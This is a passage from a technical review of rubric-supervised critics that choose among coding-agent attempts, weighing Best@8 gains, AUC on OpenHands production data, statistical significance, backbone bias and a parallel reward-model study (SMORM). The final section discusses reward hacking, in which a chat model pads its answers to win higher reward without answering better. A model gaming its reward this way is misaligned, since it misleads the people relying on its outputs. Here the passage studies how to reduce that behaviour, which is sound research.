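Every mixed-outcome task has at least one successful attempt, so a perfect critic would score 100%. The BCE-floor critic therefore achieved

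$$\frac{73.8 - 57.9}{100 - 57.9} \approx 38\%$$

of the possible improvement over random choice, compared with 14% for the outcome-only critic. In its announcement, OpenHands compares 73.8% only with the 57.9% for random choice. Of that 15.9-point gain, the outcome-only critic had already achieved 5.7 points.

The gain across all tasks is smaller. In the study's table of training checkpoints, Best@8 is 77.8% with rubrics, 74.8% without and 73.2% for random choice. The table's task set is unstated, but the figures are consistent with all 500 tasks, since a gain of 10.2 points on 148 tasks equals 3.0 points on 500. They also imply that all eight attempts succeeded on about 280 tasks and all eight failed on about 72.

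With survival labels, the advantage of rubrics grew with the number of attempts the critic chose from, from 1.4 points with two attempts to 3.9 with four and 10.2 with eight. The outcome-only critic did worse with eight attempts than with four. Shum and colleagues blamed a similar decline in critics with little training data on abnormally high scores for failed attempts. Rubric labels may have helped mainly by preventing such scores.

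Best@2 gives a rough check on this idea. When two attempts have the same outcome, it does not matter which one the critic picks. If Best@2 is an average over all pairs of attempts at each task, then

$$\text{Best@2} - \text{Random@2} = d\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the share of pairs with different outcomes and $A$ is the share of those pairs that the critic orders correctly. In a mixed-outcome task with eight attempts, $d$ is between 7/28 and 16/28. This puts $A$ between 0.66 and 0.86 for the BCE-floor critic and between 0.63 and 0.80 for the outcome-only critic. Since $d$ is the same for both, the difference in $A$ is only 0.02 to 0.06.

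The two survival critics therefore order most pairs about equally well, and the larger difference at K=8 comes from the attempts at the top of the ranking. Each agent produced four of the eight attempts, so a critic can also gain or lose at K=8 by favouring one agent's work. With merge labels, rubrics improved the ordering of pairs as well, and $A$ is at most 0.53 for the outcome-only critic and at least 0.66 for the critic with rubrics.

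### Mixed results on real use

On held-out work from OpenHands users, rubric labels raised the AUC from 0.65 to 0.69 with survival labels (BCE-floor) and lowered it from 0.64 to 0.58 with merge labels. By a standard approximation that treats segments as independent, the difference between two of these AUCs has a standard error of about 0.022. The fall (2.7 standard errors) is therefore less likely to be due to chance than the rise (1.7).

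But the test segments come from only 386 conversations, about four segments each, and segments from the same pull request share a merge label. At the extreme, if all the segments in each conversation were alike, the standard errors would double and neither change would be significant.

Wang and colleagues do not explain the fall. One possible reason is that merges depend heavily on the project and its reviewers. An outcome-only critic can learn to recognise projects that merge most of what they receive, which raises AUC when the test compares segments from different projects. Training on rubric labels directs the critic towards the agent's behaviour instead, and most of the agent's faults were only weakly associated with success in real use.

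OpenHands compares the AUC of 0.69 for survival with the 0.58 for merges and concludes that survival is the stronger training signal. The comparison does not support this, because each AUC measures how well a critic predicts its own kind of label, and survival may be easier to predict. The tests also use different numbers of segments, 1,083 for survival and 1,547 for merges. Without rubrics, the two AUCs are almost equal, at 0.65 and 0.64. A fair comparison would test every critic on both kinds of label, using the segments that have both.

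These results also can't show whether a critic would choose well between attempts in real use. Users rarely have an agent do the same job several times, so nearly all the pairs compare different requests, and $\lambda$ in Bulut's formula is close to zero. A high AUC would still be useful for deciding which finished work needs a closer look. To test selection on real requests, developers would need to run the agent several times on each one and have people judge the results.

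### The effect of the training target

Whether rubric labels helped depended on how the critic learned from outcomes. With the same rubric and survival data, changing the target from BCE-floor to MSE lowered Best@8 from 73.8% to 45.6% and the AUC on real use from 0.69 to 0.51. This 28-point drop in Best@8 is much larger than the 10.2-point difference between the critics with and without rubrics.

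Wang and colleagues conclude from the MSE result that selection requires "calibrated ranking" rather than a close fit to the survival score. But calibration usually means rescaling scores without changing their order, which leaves the same attempt on top. In Landesberg's test of five judges, recalibrating the scores in this way raised their overall correlation with the reference ratings by about 23% on average but had almost no effect on selection.

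The loss weights are another possible explanation. Squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1 are much smaller than cross-entropy penalties. If Wang and colleagues kept the same weights for all three targets, the rubric labels may have dominated training and left the success output barely trained. That would fit an AUC of 0.51, though it doesn't explain why the MSE critic's choices were worse than random.

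The target also affects the main comparison, because Wang and colleagues do not say which one the outcome-only survival critic used. The three possibilities lead to different conclusions about rubrics:

| Target of the outcome-only critic | Best@8, without → with rubrics | AUC on real use, without → with rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| BCE-floor | 63.6% → 73.8% | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| BCE-round | 63.6% → 72.1% | 0.65 → 0.54 |
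| MSE | 63.6% → 45.6% | 0.65 → 0.51 |

BCE-floor is the natural choice of target for the outcome-only critic, since Wang and colleagues compare that critic with the BCE-floor version throughout. If they used another target, the main comparison would change both the target and the use of rubric labels. The OpenHands model card describes only the released critic, so it does not show which target they used for the outcome-only one. Training an outcome-only critic with each of the three targets would settle the question.

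It is also unclear what Wang and colleagues counted as success when they measured the AUC for survival. The BCE-round and MSE critics predicted success for almost every segment and were right 54% of the time, which suggests that all the critics were given the same test and that about 54% of its segments counted as successes. Of all the segments with a survival label, 69% had a survival of exactly 1, and a cut-off of 0.5 would include more, so a cut-off of 1 is more likely. The test would then have used the same definition of success that the BCE-floor critic had learned and a different one from the BCE-round critic's, which may explain part of the gap between 0.69 and 0.54.

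### How certain the improvement is

With only 148 tasks, chance could produce a sizeable difference between two critics. If the two results came from separate samples of $n$ tasks, with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

For survival labels, the difference between 73.8% and 63.6% is 10.2 points, with a standard error of 5.4 points. That is 1.9 standard errors, just below the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 20.7 points. For merge labels, the difference is 15.0 points, or 2.7 standard errors, so the merge comparison is stronger evidence than the better-known survival comparison.

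But the samples are not separate, because both critics chose among the same attempts at the same tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a paired analysis in such cases. When two systems tend to succeed on the same questions, the uncertainty about their difference shrinks. For critics, a paired test such as McNemar's uses only the tasks on which one critic chose a success and the other a failure. If the rubric-supervised critic alone was right on $b$ tasks and the outcome-only critic alone on $c$, then

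$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}.$$

The survival results show that $b - c$ is about 15, but not how large $b$ and $c$ are. The possibilities range from a clear result to a weak one:

| Only the rubric-supervised critic right | Only the outcome-only critic right | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 36 | 21 | 2.0 |
| 54 | 39 | 1.6 |

The last row shows the largest disagreement between the critics that the two success rates allow. On tasks where seven of the eight attempts succeeded, both critics probably chose well, so $z$ is likely somewhat above 1.9. Wang and colleagues could settle the value of $z$ by publishing each critic's choice on each task.

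They also trained three versions of the rubric-supervised survival critic and highlighted the best one, and choosing the best of three makes a lucky result more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) argues that comparisons among several models should be paired and corrected for the number of comparisons. Under a simple correction for three comparisons, $z$ would have to exceed 2.39. The survival difference would meet that threshold only if the two critics disagreed on fewer than 40 tasks.

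The result also depends on which attempts were sampled. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent trajectories on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was counted. It warns that improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise, and rubric labels added 3.0 points across all 500 tasks. The warning applies less strongly here because both critics chose among the same attempts, but a new set of eight attempts per task would still change the result somewhat. Shum and colleagues generated 32 attempts per task and, for smaller values of K, reported the mean and variance over five random draws.

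Training adds randomness too, because two critics trained on the same data in a different order can rank attempts differently. Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, but they do report results for the rubric-supervised critic at five stages of training. It scored between 77.8% and 78.4% across all 500 tasks, always at least 3 points above the outcome-only critic's 74.8%. But the five checkpoints come from one run, so they don't show how much a new run would differ, and the outcome-only critic has only one checkpoint.

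In the main table, three rubric-supervised critics, trained on merges, BCE-floor and BCE-round, all reached 72% to 74%, while the two outcome-only critics reached 57% and 64%. One unlucky outcome-only run would not explain the whole pattern. But all the critics were tested on the same 148 tasks, so a peculiarity of those tasks or attempts could affect every comparison.

A larger test would help most. A study using separate samples would need about 1,330 mixed-outcome tasks, nine times as many as Wang and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. A paired test would need fewer tasks.

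### What could explain the improvement

Even if the improvement is real, it may come from the extra training data rather than the content of the rubric. The outcome-only survival critic learns only from the 8,504 records with a survival label. The rubric-supervised critic also learns from 146,024 segments without one, which gives it 18 times as many records. With merge labels instead of survival labels, it has 12 times as many.

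The two critics may also have trained for very different lengths of time. One pass through the outcome-only critic's 8,504 records takes 532 steps in batches of 16, while the rubric-supervised critic trained for 9,658 steps. Wang and colleagues do not say how many steps the outcome-only critic trained for. It had far less practice at reading long records if it made only one pass, but it may have memorised its few records if it repeated them many times.

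Wang and colleagues could separate these explanations by training further critics. Each would learn from the same outcome labels but with a different addition.

| Addition to the outcome labels | What it would mean if this critic did as well as the rubric-supervised one |
|---|---|
| More training steps, with no other labels | Longer training explains the improvement |
| Rubric labels on the 8,504 outcome-labelled records only | The extra records are unnecessary |
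| Rubric labels shuffled between segments | The content of the labels does not matter |
| Labels for the type of task, on all segments | Any labels that require reading the record would work |
| The annotator's guess at success, on all segments | A list of behaviours is unnecessary |

Restricting rubric labels to outcome-labelled records would be the simplest of these experiments, because the labels already exist. Some evidence suggests that the critic does not need all 146,024 segments without outcomes. Best@8 on all 500 tasks was already 78.0% at step 2,000, after about a fifth of the data. But by then the critic had received rubric labels for about 30,000 of these segments, so the result does not show that it needs none of them.

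Shuffling would give each segment the rubric labels of another segment chosen at random. Each feature would stay as common as before, but its label would no longer depend on what the agent did. Because random labels give the critic nothing to learn from the record and could make it worse, the critic's failure with shuffled labels would not prove that the rubric's particular behaviours matter.

Labels for the type of task would be a fairer test, since the critic has to read the record to predict them. For segments without a user reply, the annotation form already records whether the agent was fixing a bug, writing documentation or doing one of six other kinds of work. These labels describe the request, not the quality of the work. If they helped as much as the rubric, the rubric's benefit would come from practice in reading agents' records.

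To test whether the critic needs separate behaviours, developers could add one question to the annotation form, asking for the probability that the work succeeded, and train the critic on that single number for every segment. The annotator, o3, is a much larger model than the critic, and its judgement may be valuable even as a single number. If this worked as well as the rubric, developers could skip writing and checking 24 features, although the critic would no longer report specific problems to users. If the rubric worked better, that would be good evidence that breaking success down into behaviours helps.

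It would also be useful to know how well o3 chooses among the same eight attempts when it scores them directly. If o3 chose no better than chance, the critic would be unlikely to have gained by copying its overall judgement, and the benefit would have to come from the specific behaviours or from the additional training. Wang and colleagues compare the speed of o3 and the critic, but not the quality of their choices.

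## Testing whether the improvement carries over to other agents and data

A critic that ranks one agent's attempts well may rank another's badly. Before relying on a critic, a developer needs to know whether it works with a different agent backbone, in production (real use) if it was trained on benchmarks, and with other kinds of task or agent software. Wang and colleagues compared critics with and without rubric labels on two backbones. They also tested a benchmark-trained critic in production, but did not test whether rubric labels help a critic carry over from benchmarks to production. All their agents did coding work in the OpenHands software, so other tasks and software remain untested.

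### Results for each backbone

Wang and colleagues had the critics choose among the four SWE-bench attempts by the Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent, among the four by the Claude Opus 4.5 agent, and among all eight. The table shows the gain over random choice on mixed-outcome tasks, in percentage points.

| Critic | Sonnet, 4 attempts | Opus, 4 attempts | Both, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark records only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
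| Survival labels, outcome-only | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Survival labels and rubrics, BCE-floor | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
| Survival labels and rubrics, BCE-round | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Survival labels and rubrics, MSE | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

Rubric labels (with BCE-floor) lowered performance by 3.1 points on Sonnet and raised it by 10.7 on Opus. The average improvement across the two agents was 3.8 points, much less than the 10.2-point gap between the same two critics when they choose among all eight attempts.

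The rubric-supervised BCE-floor and MSE critics beat random choice on both backbones. The BCE-round critic did slightly worse than random choice on Opus, which contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that rubric-supervised critics keep positive gains on both. All three did better than the outcome-only critic on Opus but worse on Sonnet.

The gains within each agent are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues do not give the number of tasks behind them, but it can't exceed 148, because a task with mixed outcomes among one agent's four attempts also has mixed outcomes among all eight. Suppose each agent's figures cover only the $n$ tasks on which its own attempts were mixed, and let $p_i$ be the share of successes on task $i$. For a critic that chose at random, the standard error of the gain would be

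$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{0.1875}{148}} \approx 3.6 \text{ points},$$

since $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.1875 when one or three of the four attempts succeed and 0.25 when two do. The BCE-floor critic's gains of 3.9 and 2.6 points are therefore about one standard error or less, and chance could easily produce them. The outcome-only critic's loss of 8.1 points on Opus is up to 2.3 standard errors. The evidence that this critic chose badly on Opus is stronger than the evidence that the rubric-supervised one chose well.

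Wang and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank, in which a task scores 1 if the critic ranks a success first, 1/2 if the highest-ranked success is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. Rubric labels changed it little, raising it from 0.72 to 0.74 on Opus and lowering it from 0.77 to 0.76 on Sonnet.

### Whether the critic favours the stronger agent

The BCE-floor critic gains 15.9 points when choosing among eight attempts, about four times its gain on Sonnet and six times its gain on Opus. Having more attempts to choose from may explain some of this. But each agent supplied four of the eight, so a critic could also gain by identifying which agent wrote each attempt and favouring the stronger agent. If Opus solves a task four times and Sonnet fails it four times, a critic that favours Opus's writing style will choose correctly without judging the work.

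This explanation is an inference, because Wang and colleagues do not report how often each critic picked each agent, but the table gives it some support. Within each agent, the BCE-round critic was close to random and the MSE critic was slightly better than random. When choosing among both agents, however, the BCE-round critic gained 14.2 points and the MSE critic lost 12.3. If Opus was the stronger agent, a preference for Opus could explain the gain and a preference for Sonnet could explain the loss.

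The results for different numbers of attempts point the same way. Suppose a critic always takes an Opus attempt when one is available and otherwise chooses at random. Let $D$ be its gain with all eight attempts. If it instead receives $K$ attempts drawn at random from the eight, and $q_K$ is the chance that none of them is from Opus, its gain is

$$D\,(1 - 2q_K), \qquad q_2 = \tfrac{6}{28}, \quad q_4 = \tfrac{1}{70}, \quad q_8 = 0.$$

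A random set of four includes an Opus attempt 69 times out of 70, so this critic would gain almost nothing from eight attempts instead of four. A critic that recognised good work would normally keep improving with more attempts. The table compares the measured gains with this rule, using $D = 14.5$, a value chosen to fit.

| Critic or rule | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
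| Merge labels and rubrics | +9.0 | +14.6 | +14.2 |
| Survival labels and rubrics, BCE-floor | +8.9 | +14.8 | +15.9 |
| Survival labels and rubrics, BCE-round | +9.1 | +14.0 | +14.2 |
| Always prefer Opus | +8.3 | +14.1 | +14.5 |
| Survival labels, outcome-only | +7.5 | +10.9 | +5.7 |
| Survival labels and rubrics, MSE | −4.2 | −10.3 | −12.3 |
| Benchmark records only | −8.6 | −13.6 | −12.3 |
| Always prefer Sonnet | −8.3 | −14.1 | −14.5 |

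The three most successful critics perform within about 1.5 points of the rule that always prefers Opus. This closeness may be partly luck, since each measured gain has a standard error of about 3 or 4 points and all the critics chose among the same attempts.

Whether $D = 14.5$ is realistic depends on how much stronger Opus was. The two agents can only differ on the 148 mixed-outcome tasks, so if Opus solved $g$ points more than Sonnet across all 500 tasks, always choosing Opus would gain

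$$D = \frac{g}{2}\times\frac{500}{148} \approx 1.7\,g$$

on the mixed-outcome subset. A gain of 14.5 points requires $g$ to be about 8.6. Given the average of 73.2% for both agents together, Opus would then have solved about 77.5% of the 500 tasks and Sonnet about 69%. In that case a single Opus attempt, with no critic, would have done almost as well as the BCE-floor critic choosing among eight attempts, which solved 77.8%.

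Published results for the two models give a wide range for the gain from always choosing Opus. The Qwen team at Alibaba ran both models in OpenHands for its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), and Opus solved 79.0% and Sonnet 74.6%. With that gap of 4.4 points, always choosing Opus would gain 7.4 points, about half of what the BCE-floor critic achieved. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) reports that Sonnet solved 72.8% with the current software, which lets the model reason at length before acting, and 64.6% with an older version. If Sonnet solved 72.8% in Wang and colleagues' runs, Opus must have solved 73.6% to give the same average, and the gain would be 1.4 points. If Sonnet solved 64.6%, the gain would be 29 points.

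Wang and colleagues could settle this from the attempts they already have. They could count how often each critic picked Opus and report the success rate of always picking it. They could also split the gain on each task into two parts:

$$y - \bar p = (p_a - \bar p) + (y - p_a).$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the chosen attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, $\bar p$ is the success rate across all eight attempts, and $p_a$ is the success rate across the chosen agent's four attempts. Suppose Opus solves a task three times out of four and Sonnet once, and the critic picks a successful Opus attempt. The critic's gain is 0.5, of which 0.25 comes from choosing Opus and 0.25 from choosing a successful attempt among Opus's four.

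*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) compares its verifier with the strongest single agent, which Wang and colleagues did not do. The verifier, a language model, chose among three attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, one each from agents running on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Its choices solved 78.2% of the tasks, compared with 76.1% for the average agent and 76.8% for the Opus agent, the strongest. Always choosing the Opus agent's attempt would therefore have given 0.7 points of the 2.1-point gain over the average, and the verifier added the other 1.4 points, or seven tasks.

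A preference for Opus could be justified. If Opus tests more carefully, a critic that recognises careful testing will pick it more often. But that ability should also help the critic choose among Opus's own attempts, where the BCE-floor critic gained only 2.6 points and the BCE-round critic lost 1.2. Until the researchers report each critic's choices, the 15.9-point gain is weak evidence that rubric labels help a critic judge the work itself.

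### From benchmarks to production

Wang and colleagues also trained a critic on the 4,238 SWE-Gym trajectories alone. On held-out work from OpenHands users, its AUC was 0.48 for merges and 0.45 for code survival. OpenHands describes this as worse than random, but 0.45 is only 1.4 to 2.8 standard errors below 0.5, depending on how similar the segments in each conversation are, so the critic may be no worse than chance.

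This result shows the value of production data rather than rubrics. Adding production outcomes to the training data, without rubric labels, raised the AUC to 0.64 for merges and 0.65 for survival. OpenHands' announcement compares the benchmark-trained critic only with the rubric-supervised ones, which scored 0.58 and 0.69, so readers can't tell that critics without rubrics had already achieved most or all of the improvement.

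Adding production outcomes also increased the amount of training data. The critic had 4,238 outcome labels from benchmarks alone, 8,504 with survival labels added and 12,441 with merge labels added. Training on an equal number of labels from each source would show how much the source itself matters. Wang and colleagues set aside about a fifth of the segments with outcomes for testing, but do not say whether the same software projects appeared in both the training and test sets, so it is unclear how new the test segments were to the critics. They warn that a critic trained on one deployment may not transfer to other users or products.

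The benchmark-trained critic also did badly on SWE-bench, which is much closer to its training data. It chose a successful attempt on 45.6% of the mixed-outcome tasks, compared with 57.9% for random choice. Its AUC there was 0.59, so it again made bad choices despite a fair AUC. The critic gained 3.9 points when choosing among Sonnet's attempts but lost 8.8 among Opus's. Its loss among all eight attempts is consistent with a tendency to favour Sonnet's.

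Wang and colleagues do not say whether this critic also learned rubric labels. To find out whether rubrics help a critic move from benchmarks to production, they would need to train several critics on the same SWE-Gym outcomes and test each one in production:

| Rubric labels used in training | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| None | The starting point |
| SWE-Gym trajectories only | Whether rubrics alone make benchmark training transfer |
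| SWE-Gym and production segments | Whether rubrics can replace production outcomes |

The last case matters most in practice, because a developer launching a new service can annotate production records long before many pull requests have closed. In Xie and colleagues' image experiments, auxiliary labels from the new setting improved accuracy there without any outcomes from it, which gives some reason for optimism. A coding critic faces an additional problem, because loops were associated with failure in SWE-Gym but not in production, and rubric labels can't correct what the critic has learned about the consequences of loops.

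### Do rubrics teach features that agents share?

To explain the backbone results, Wang and colleagues propose that an outcome-only critic relies on cues peculiar to one backbone, while rubric labels teach a critic signs of failure that backbones share, such as incomplete edits. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and it resembles the toy case in which the critic used a closing summary as a proxy for testing. But the researchers measured only which attempts the critics chose, not which features the critics used to choose them.

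Wang and colleagues also describe the outcome-only critic as overfitting to Sonnet. That would mean it had learned cues from Sonnet's records in training, but they do not report which backbones produced the training data. Sonnet may well have been more common than Opus, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, two months after Sonnet 4.5. A count of training segments by backbone would show whether it was.

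A less favourable possibility is that rubric training made the results less variable without teaching the critic anything new about failure. Within a single agent, the rubric-supervised critics' gains range from −1.2 to +3.9 points, while the outcome-only critic's range from −8.1 to +7.0. If the outcome-only critic relied on a cue that happened to help with Sonnet and hurt with Opus, rubric training could have moved both results towards zero just by weakening that cue. That would still be useful to a developer who doesn't know which agents the critic will be used with, but it would not make the critic good at choosing.

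Researchers could use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the critic's internal activations, to test whether they reveal which agent made an attempt. Wang and colleagues have attempts from both agents at the same SWE-bench tasks, so researchers could train the probe to identify the agent on some tasks and test it on the rest. Guessing would be right half the time. If rubric labels lead the critic to ignore the agent's identity, the probe should be less accurate on the rubric-supervised critic than on the outcome-only one.

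A successful probe would show only that the critic retains information about the agent's identity, which it may not use in the success score. To test whether it does, researchers could compare the scores of failed attempts by Opus and Sonnet at the same task. If Opus's attempts score higher, the critic is probably giving Opus credit for something other than the outcome. Researchers could also rewrite the messages in some Sonnet records in Opus's style, leaving every action and output unchanged. A critic that judges behaviour should give nearly the same score before and after.

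The rubric outputs offer a more direct check. If the critic has learned to recognise insufficient testing in general, it should predict o3's label about as well on Opus's attempts as on Sonnet's. The annotator has already labelled SWE-bench trajectories, so this check only requires computing a separate AUC for each agent.

Leaving an agent out of training would be the strongest test. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) ran this test on Precog-RM, a different kind of outcome predictor that uses no rubrics. Precog-RM receives each action and its result as a list of numbers from a text encoder. It scores a new attempt by whether the attempt lies closer to known successes or known failures at the same task. They collected attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and GPT-5-mini at customer-service, function-calling and medical tasks, and trained the predictor on every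 combination of the three agents. All the test tasks were new to the predictor.

| Agents in the training data | Average AUC on agents in training | Average AUC on agents left out |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Two | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| All three | 0.87 | – |

Adding a second agent to the training data recovered more than half of the AUC that the predictor lost on an unfamiliar agent. These AUCs compare attempts at the same task, so differences in task difficulty can't inflate them. But Precog-RM has an advantage over Wang and colleagues' critic because it receives four successful and four failed attempts at each new task before it scores anything.

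The same design would work for rubrics. Researchers could train critics with and without rubric labels on all but one backbone, test them on the one left out, and repeat this for each backbone. If rubric labels help critics learn features shared across backbones, their advantage should be larger on the left-out backbone than on those used in training. The experiment should include a control whose training data cover more backbones but have no rubric labels, since Gill and colleagues' results suggest that variety alone produces much of the transfer. OpenHands users' records may already cover enough backbones for this.

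### Newer agents and other software

Both agents in the backbone test date from late 2025, run on Anthropic models and use OpenHands. Two models from one developer may share behaviours that other developers' models lack, so success on both would be only modest evidence that the improvement carries over to other agents.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of the critic on newer agents. In *The Verification Stack*, Wang and Smith (2026) describe the critic as part of OpenHands' commercial service but refer readers to the March announcement for its accuracy. Their new figures are for a separate code-review bot. The OpenHands model card reports no test results either. The model is public, so anyone with attempts from a newer agent could score them with it, but to measure the benefit of rubrics on that agent, they would also have to train an outcome-only critic for comparison.

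A fixed rubric may also become outdated as agents improve. A newer agent might rarely repeat a failed command but make mistakes that none of the 24 features covers. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) describes a system that revises its list of behaviours whenever the agent's software changes. The system turns recurring failures into new criteria, then has a judge who doesn't know the outcomes apply the old and new criteria to fresh trajectories. It measures how well each criterion separates successes from failures, how many current failures it covers, and how much it overlaps with the others. A language-model judge can use a revised list immediately, whereas a trained critic needs new labels and further training. Developers could still run a similar check on a trained critic's features, recalculating each one's effect on success for every new agent and retraining only when the effects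 have changed.

Changing the agent software changes the record itself, including tool names, command formats and how the agent signals that it has finished. Results from training agents suggest that this could matter. The Qwen team trained models on trajectories from one agent framework, tested them in others, and found little transfer. Training on OpenHands trajectories helped little in another framework, SWE-agent, although training on SWE-agent trajectories helped moderately in OpenHands. Performance also rose when the training data included more tool-call formats, with the amount of data held constant. A critic's task is easier because it only reads tool calls rather than writing them, but Wang and colleagues trained their critic on records from a single framework. Converting some of those records into other formats would be an easy precaution.

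A verifier's accuracy can vary widely between sources of tasks, even when the agent and its software stay the same. *SWE-Critix* took all its trajectories from one model in OpenHands, working on tasks from three collections. The verifier was right on 82% of test trajectories from SWE-Smith, 78% from SWE-rebench and 62% from R2E-Gym. About 68% of the R2E-Gym trajectories had succeeded, so always predicting success would have been more accurate there. All three collections were in the training data, and a collection left out of training would be a harder test. R2E-Gym contributed the least training data, which may be why accuracy was lowest there.

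## Reward models trained on attribute scores beside preferences

Reward models for chat assistants offer a parallel test of rubric supervision, because some developers train them on a similar mix of labels. The main label records which of two answers people preferred, and extra labels score each answer on attributes such as correctness and verbosity. Preferences are plentiful and cheap to collect, but careful attribute scores are rare, unlike in coding, where a critic has many rubric labels and few outcomes.

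In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network, SMORM (single and multi-objective reward model), on both preferences and attribute scores. Their main concern was reward hacking, in which a chat model learns to get high rewards without giving better answers, for example by padding its responses.

### One network with two heads

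The shared network turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a list of numbers, $f(x,y)$. Two small output layers, called heads, read this list. The preference head returns one score, and the attribute head returns one score per attribute. Training minimises the sum of two penalties:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{D_S}\!\left[\ln \sigma\!\big(w_S^\top f(x,y_c) - w_S^\top f(x,y_r)\big)\right] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{D_M}\big\lVert W_M^\top f(x,y) - r \big\rVert^2 .$$

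The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, the usual choice for preferences, averaged over the preference data $D_S$. In each pair, $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The weights $w_S$ belong to the preference head, and $\sigma$ converts the gap between the two scores into a probability that people prefer $y_c$. The second term averages over the attribute data $D_M$, where $W_M$ holds the attribute head's weights, $r$ lists the labelled attribute scores, and the double bars stand for the sum of squared errors over all attributes. The two datasets need not contain the same prompts or answers.

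Suppose the preference head gives 1.2 to the chosen answer and 0.4 to the rejected one. The gap is 0.8, so the first penalty is $-\ln \sigma(0.8) \approx 0.37$. With the scores the wrong way round it would be 1.17. For the second penalty, take three attributes on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Attribute | Chosen: label | Chosen: prediction | Squared error | Rejected: label | Rejected: prediction | Squared error |
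|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Correctness | 4 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Verbosity | 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 2.25 | | | 1.50 |

The average over the two answers is 1.88, and the total loss is 0.37 + 1.88 = 2.25. In this example the attributes account for most of the loss even though both terms have a weight of 1, which is also Zhang and colleagues' default. Their preference head did better than a model trained on preferences alone when the attribute term had a weight of 0.01, 0.1 or 1, but slightly worse at a weight of 10.

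The preference term compares two answers to the same prompt, so anything that raises both scores equally, such as an easy question, cancels out. The head therefore trains directly on the choice between answers. The coding critic's loss lacks this advantage because the critic learns from separate successes and failures, and it can reduce its loss by learning which tasks are easy.

### Selecting answers and training a chat model

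Zhang and colleagues tested their reward models in two ways. The first was best-of-n selection, in which a chat model wrote $n$ answers to each prompt and the reward model picked one, with $n$ rising from 1 to 405. The second was reinforcement learning with the reward model's score as the reward. They left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original chat model, and leaving it out makes flaws in a reward easier to exploit.

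For the test on unfamiliar prompts, Zhang and colleagues trained the reward models on preferences from the Skywork80K dataset and took the test prompts from another dataset, Unified-Feedback. The attribute scores came from HelpSteer2, which contains 20,000 examples scored by people. They kept only the HelpSteer2 examples that also appeared in Skywork80K, so the joint model had extra labels but no extra text. The reward models and the chat model all started from Gemma 2B, a small open language model.

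A "gold" reward model, a language model with 7 billion parameters trained on the full Unified-Feedback collection, then scored the resulting answers. A rise in the gold score therefore means closer agreement with a larger reward model, which may itself be biased toward long or polished answers.

By that measure, joint training did better than every alternative in both tests. In best-of-n selection, averaging the scores of separately trained preference and attribute models did worse than using the preference model alone. Zhang and colleagues put this down to the attribute model, which had little data and whose errors carried over into the average. In the joint model, the preference head alone did about as well as the average of both heads. Developers can therefore ignore the attribute head when they use the model, much as a coding critic can rank attempts by its success score alone.

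When the reward models were built on the larger Mistral 7B, the preference-only model showed no clear reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts, though the joint model still achieved higher gold scores. The risk of reward hacking, which the attribute scores were meant to reduce, therefore depends partly on the base model.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how reinforcement learning changed the answers. With the preference-only reward, complexity and verbosity rose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. All five rose when the joint model's preference head supplied the reward. But these scores came from the joint model's attribute head, so the same network supplied both the second chat model's reward and its scores. In a separate comparison on 500 prompts, GPT-4o preferred the chat model trained with the joint reward to the one trained with the preference-only reward in 71% to 76%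 of comparisons. GPT-4o is independent of the joint model, but no person judged the answers.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of answers, measures how often a reward model scores the better answer higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the average percentage over RewardBench's four categories. The runs with 400,000 preference pairs used UltraFeedback, a large set of attribute scores written by GPT models, and the runs with 40,000 used HelpSteer2.

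| Starting network and preference pairs | Preferences only | Joint, preference head | Attributes only | Joint, attribute head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Both heads gained in every row. The preference head gained more with 40,000 pairs (6.8 and 9.3 points) than with 400,000 (4.6 and 3.5). This is encouraging for coding critics, because their outcome labels are scarce. But the attribute data changed along with the number of pairs, so better attribute labels could also explain the difference. More than half of the Gemma gain with 40,000 pairs came from the safety category, which tests whether the model prefers the right response to an unsafe request.

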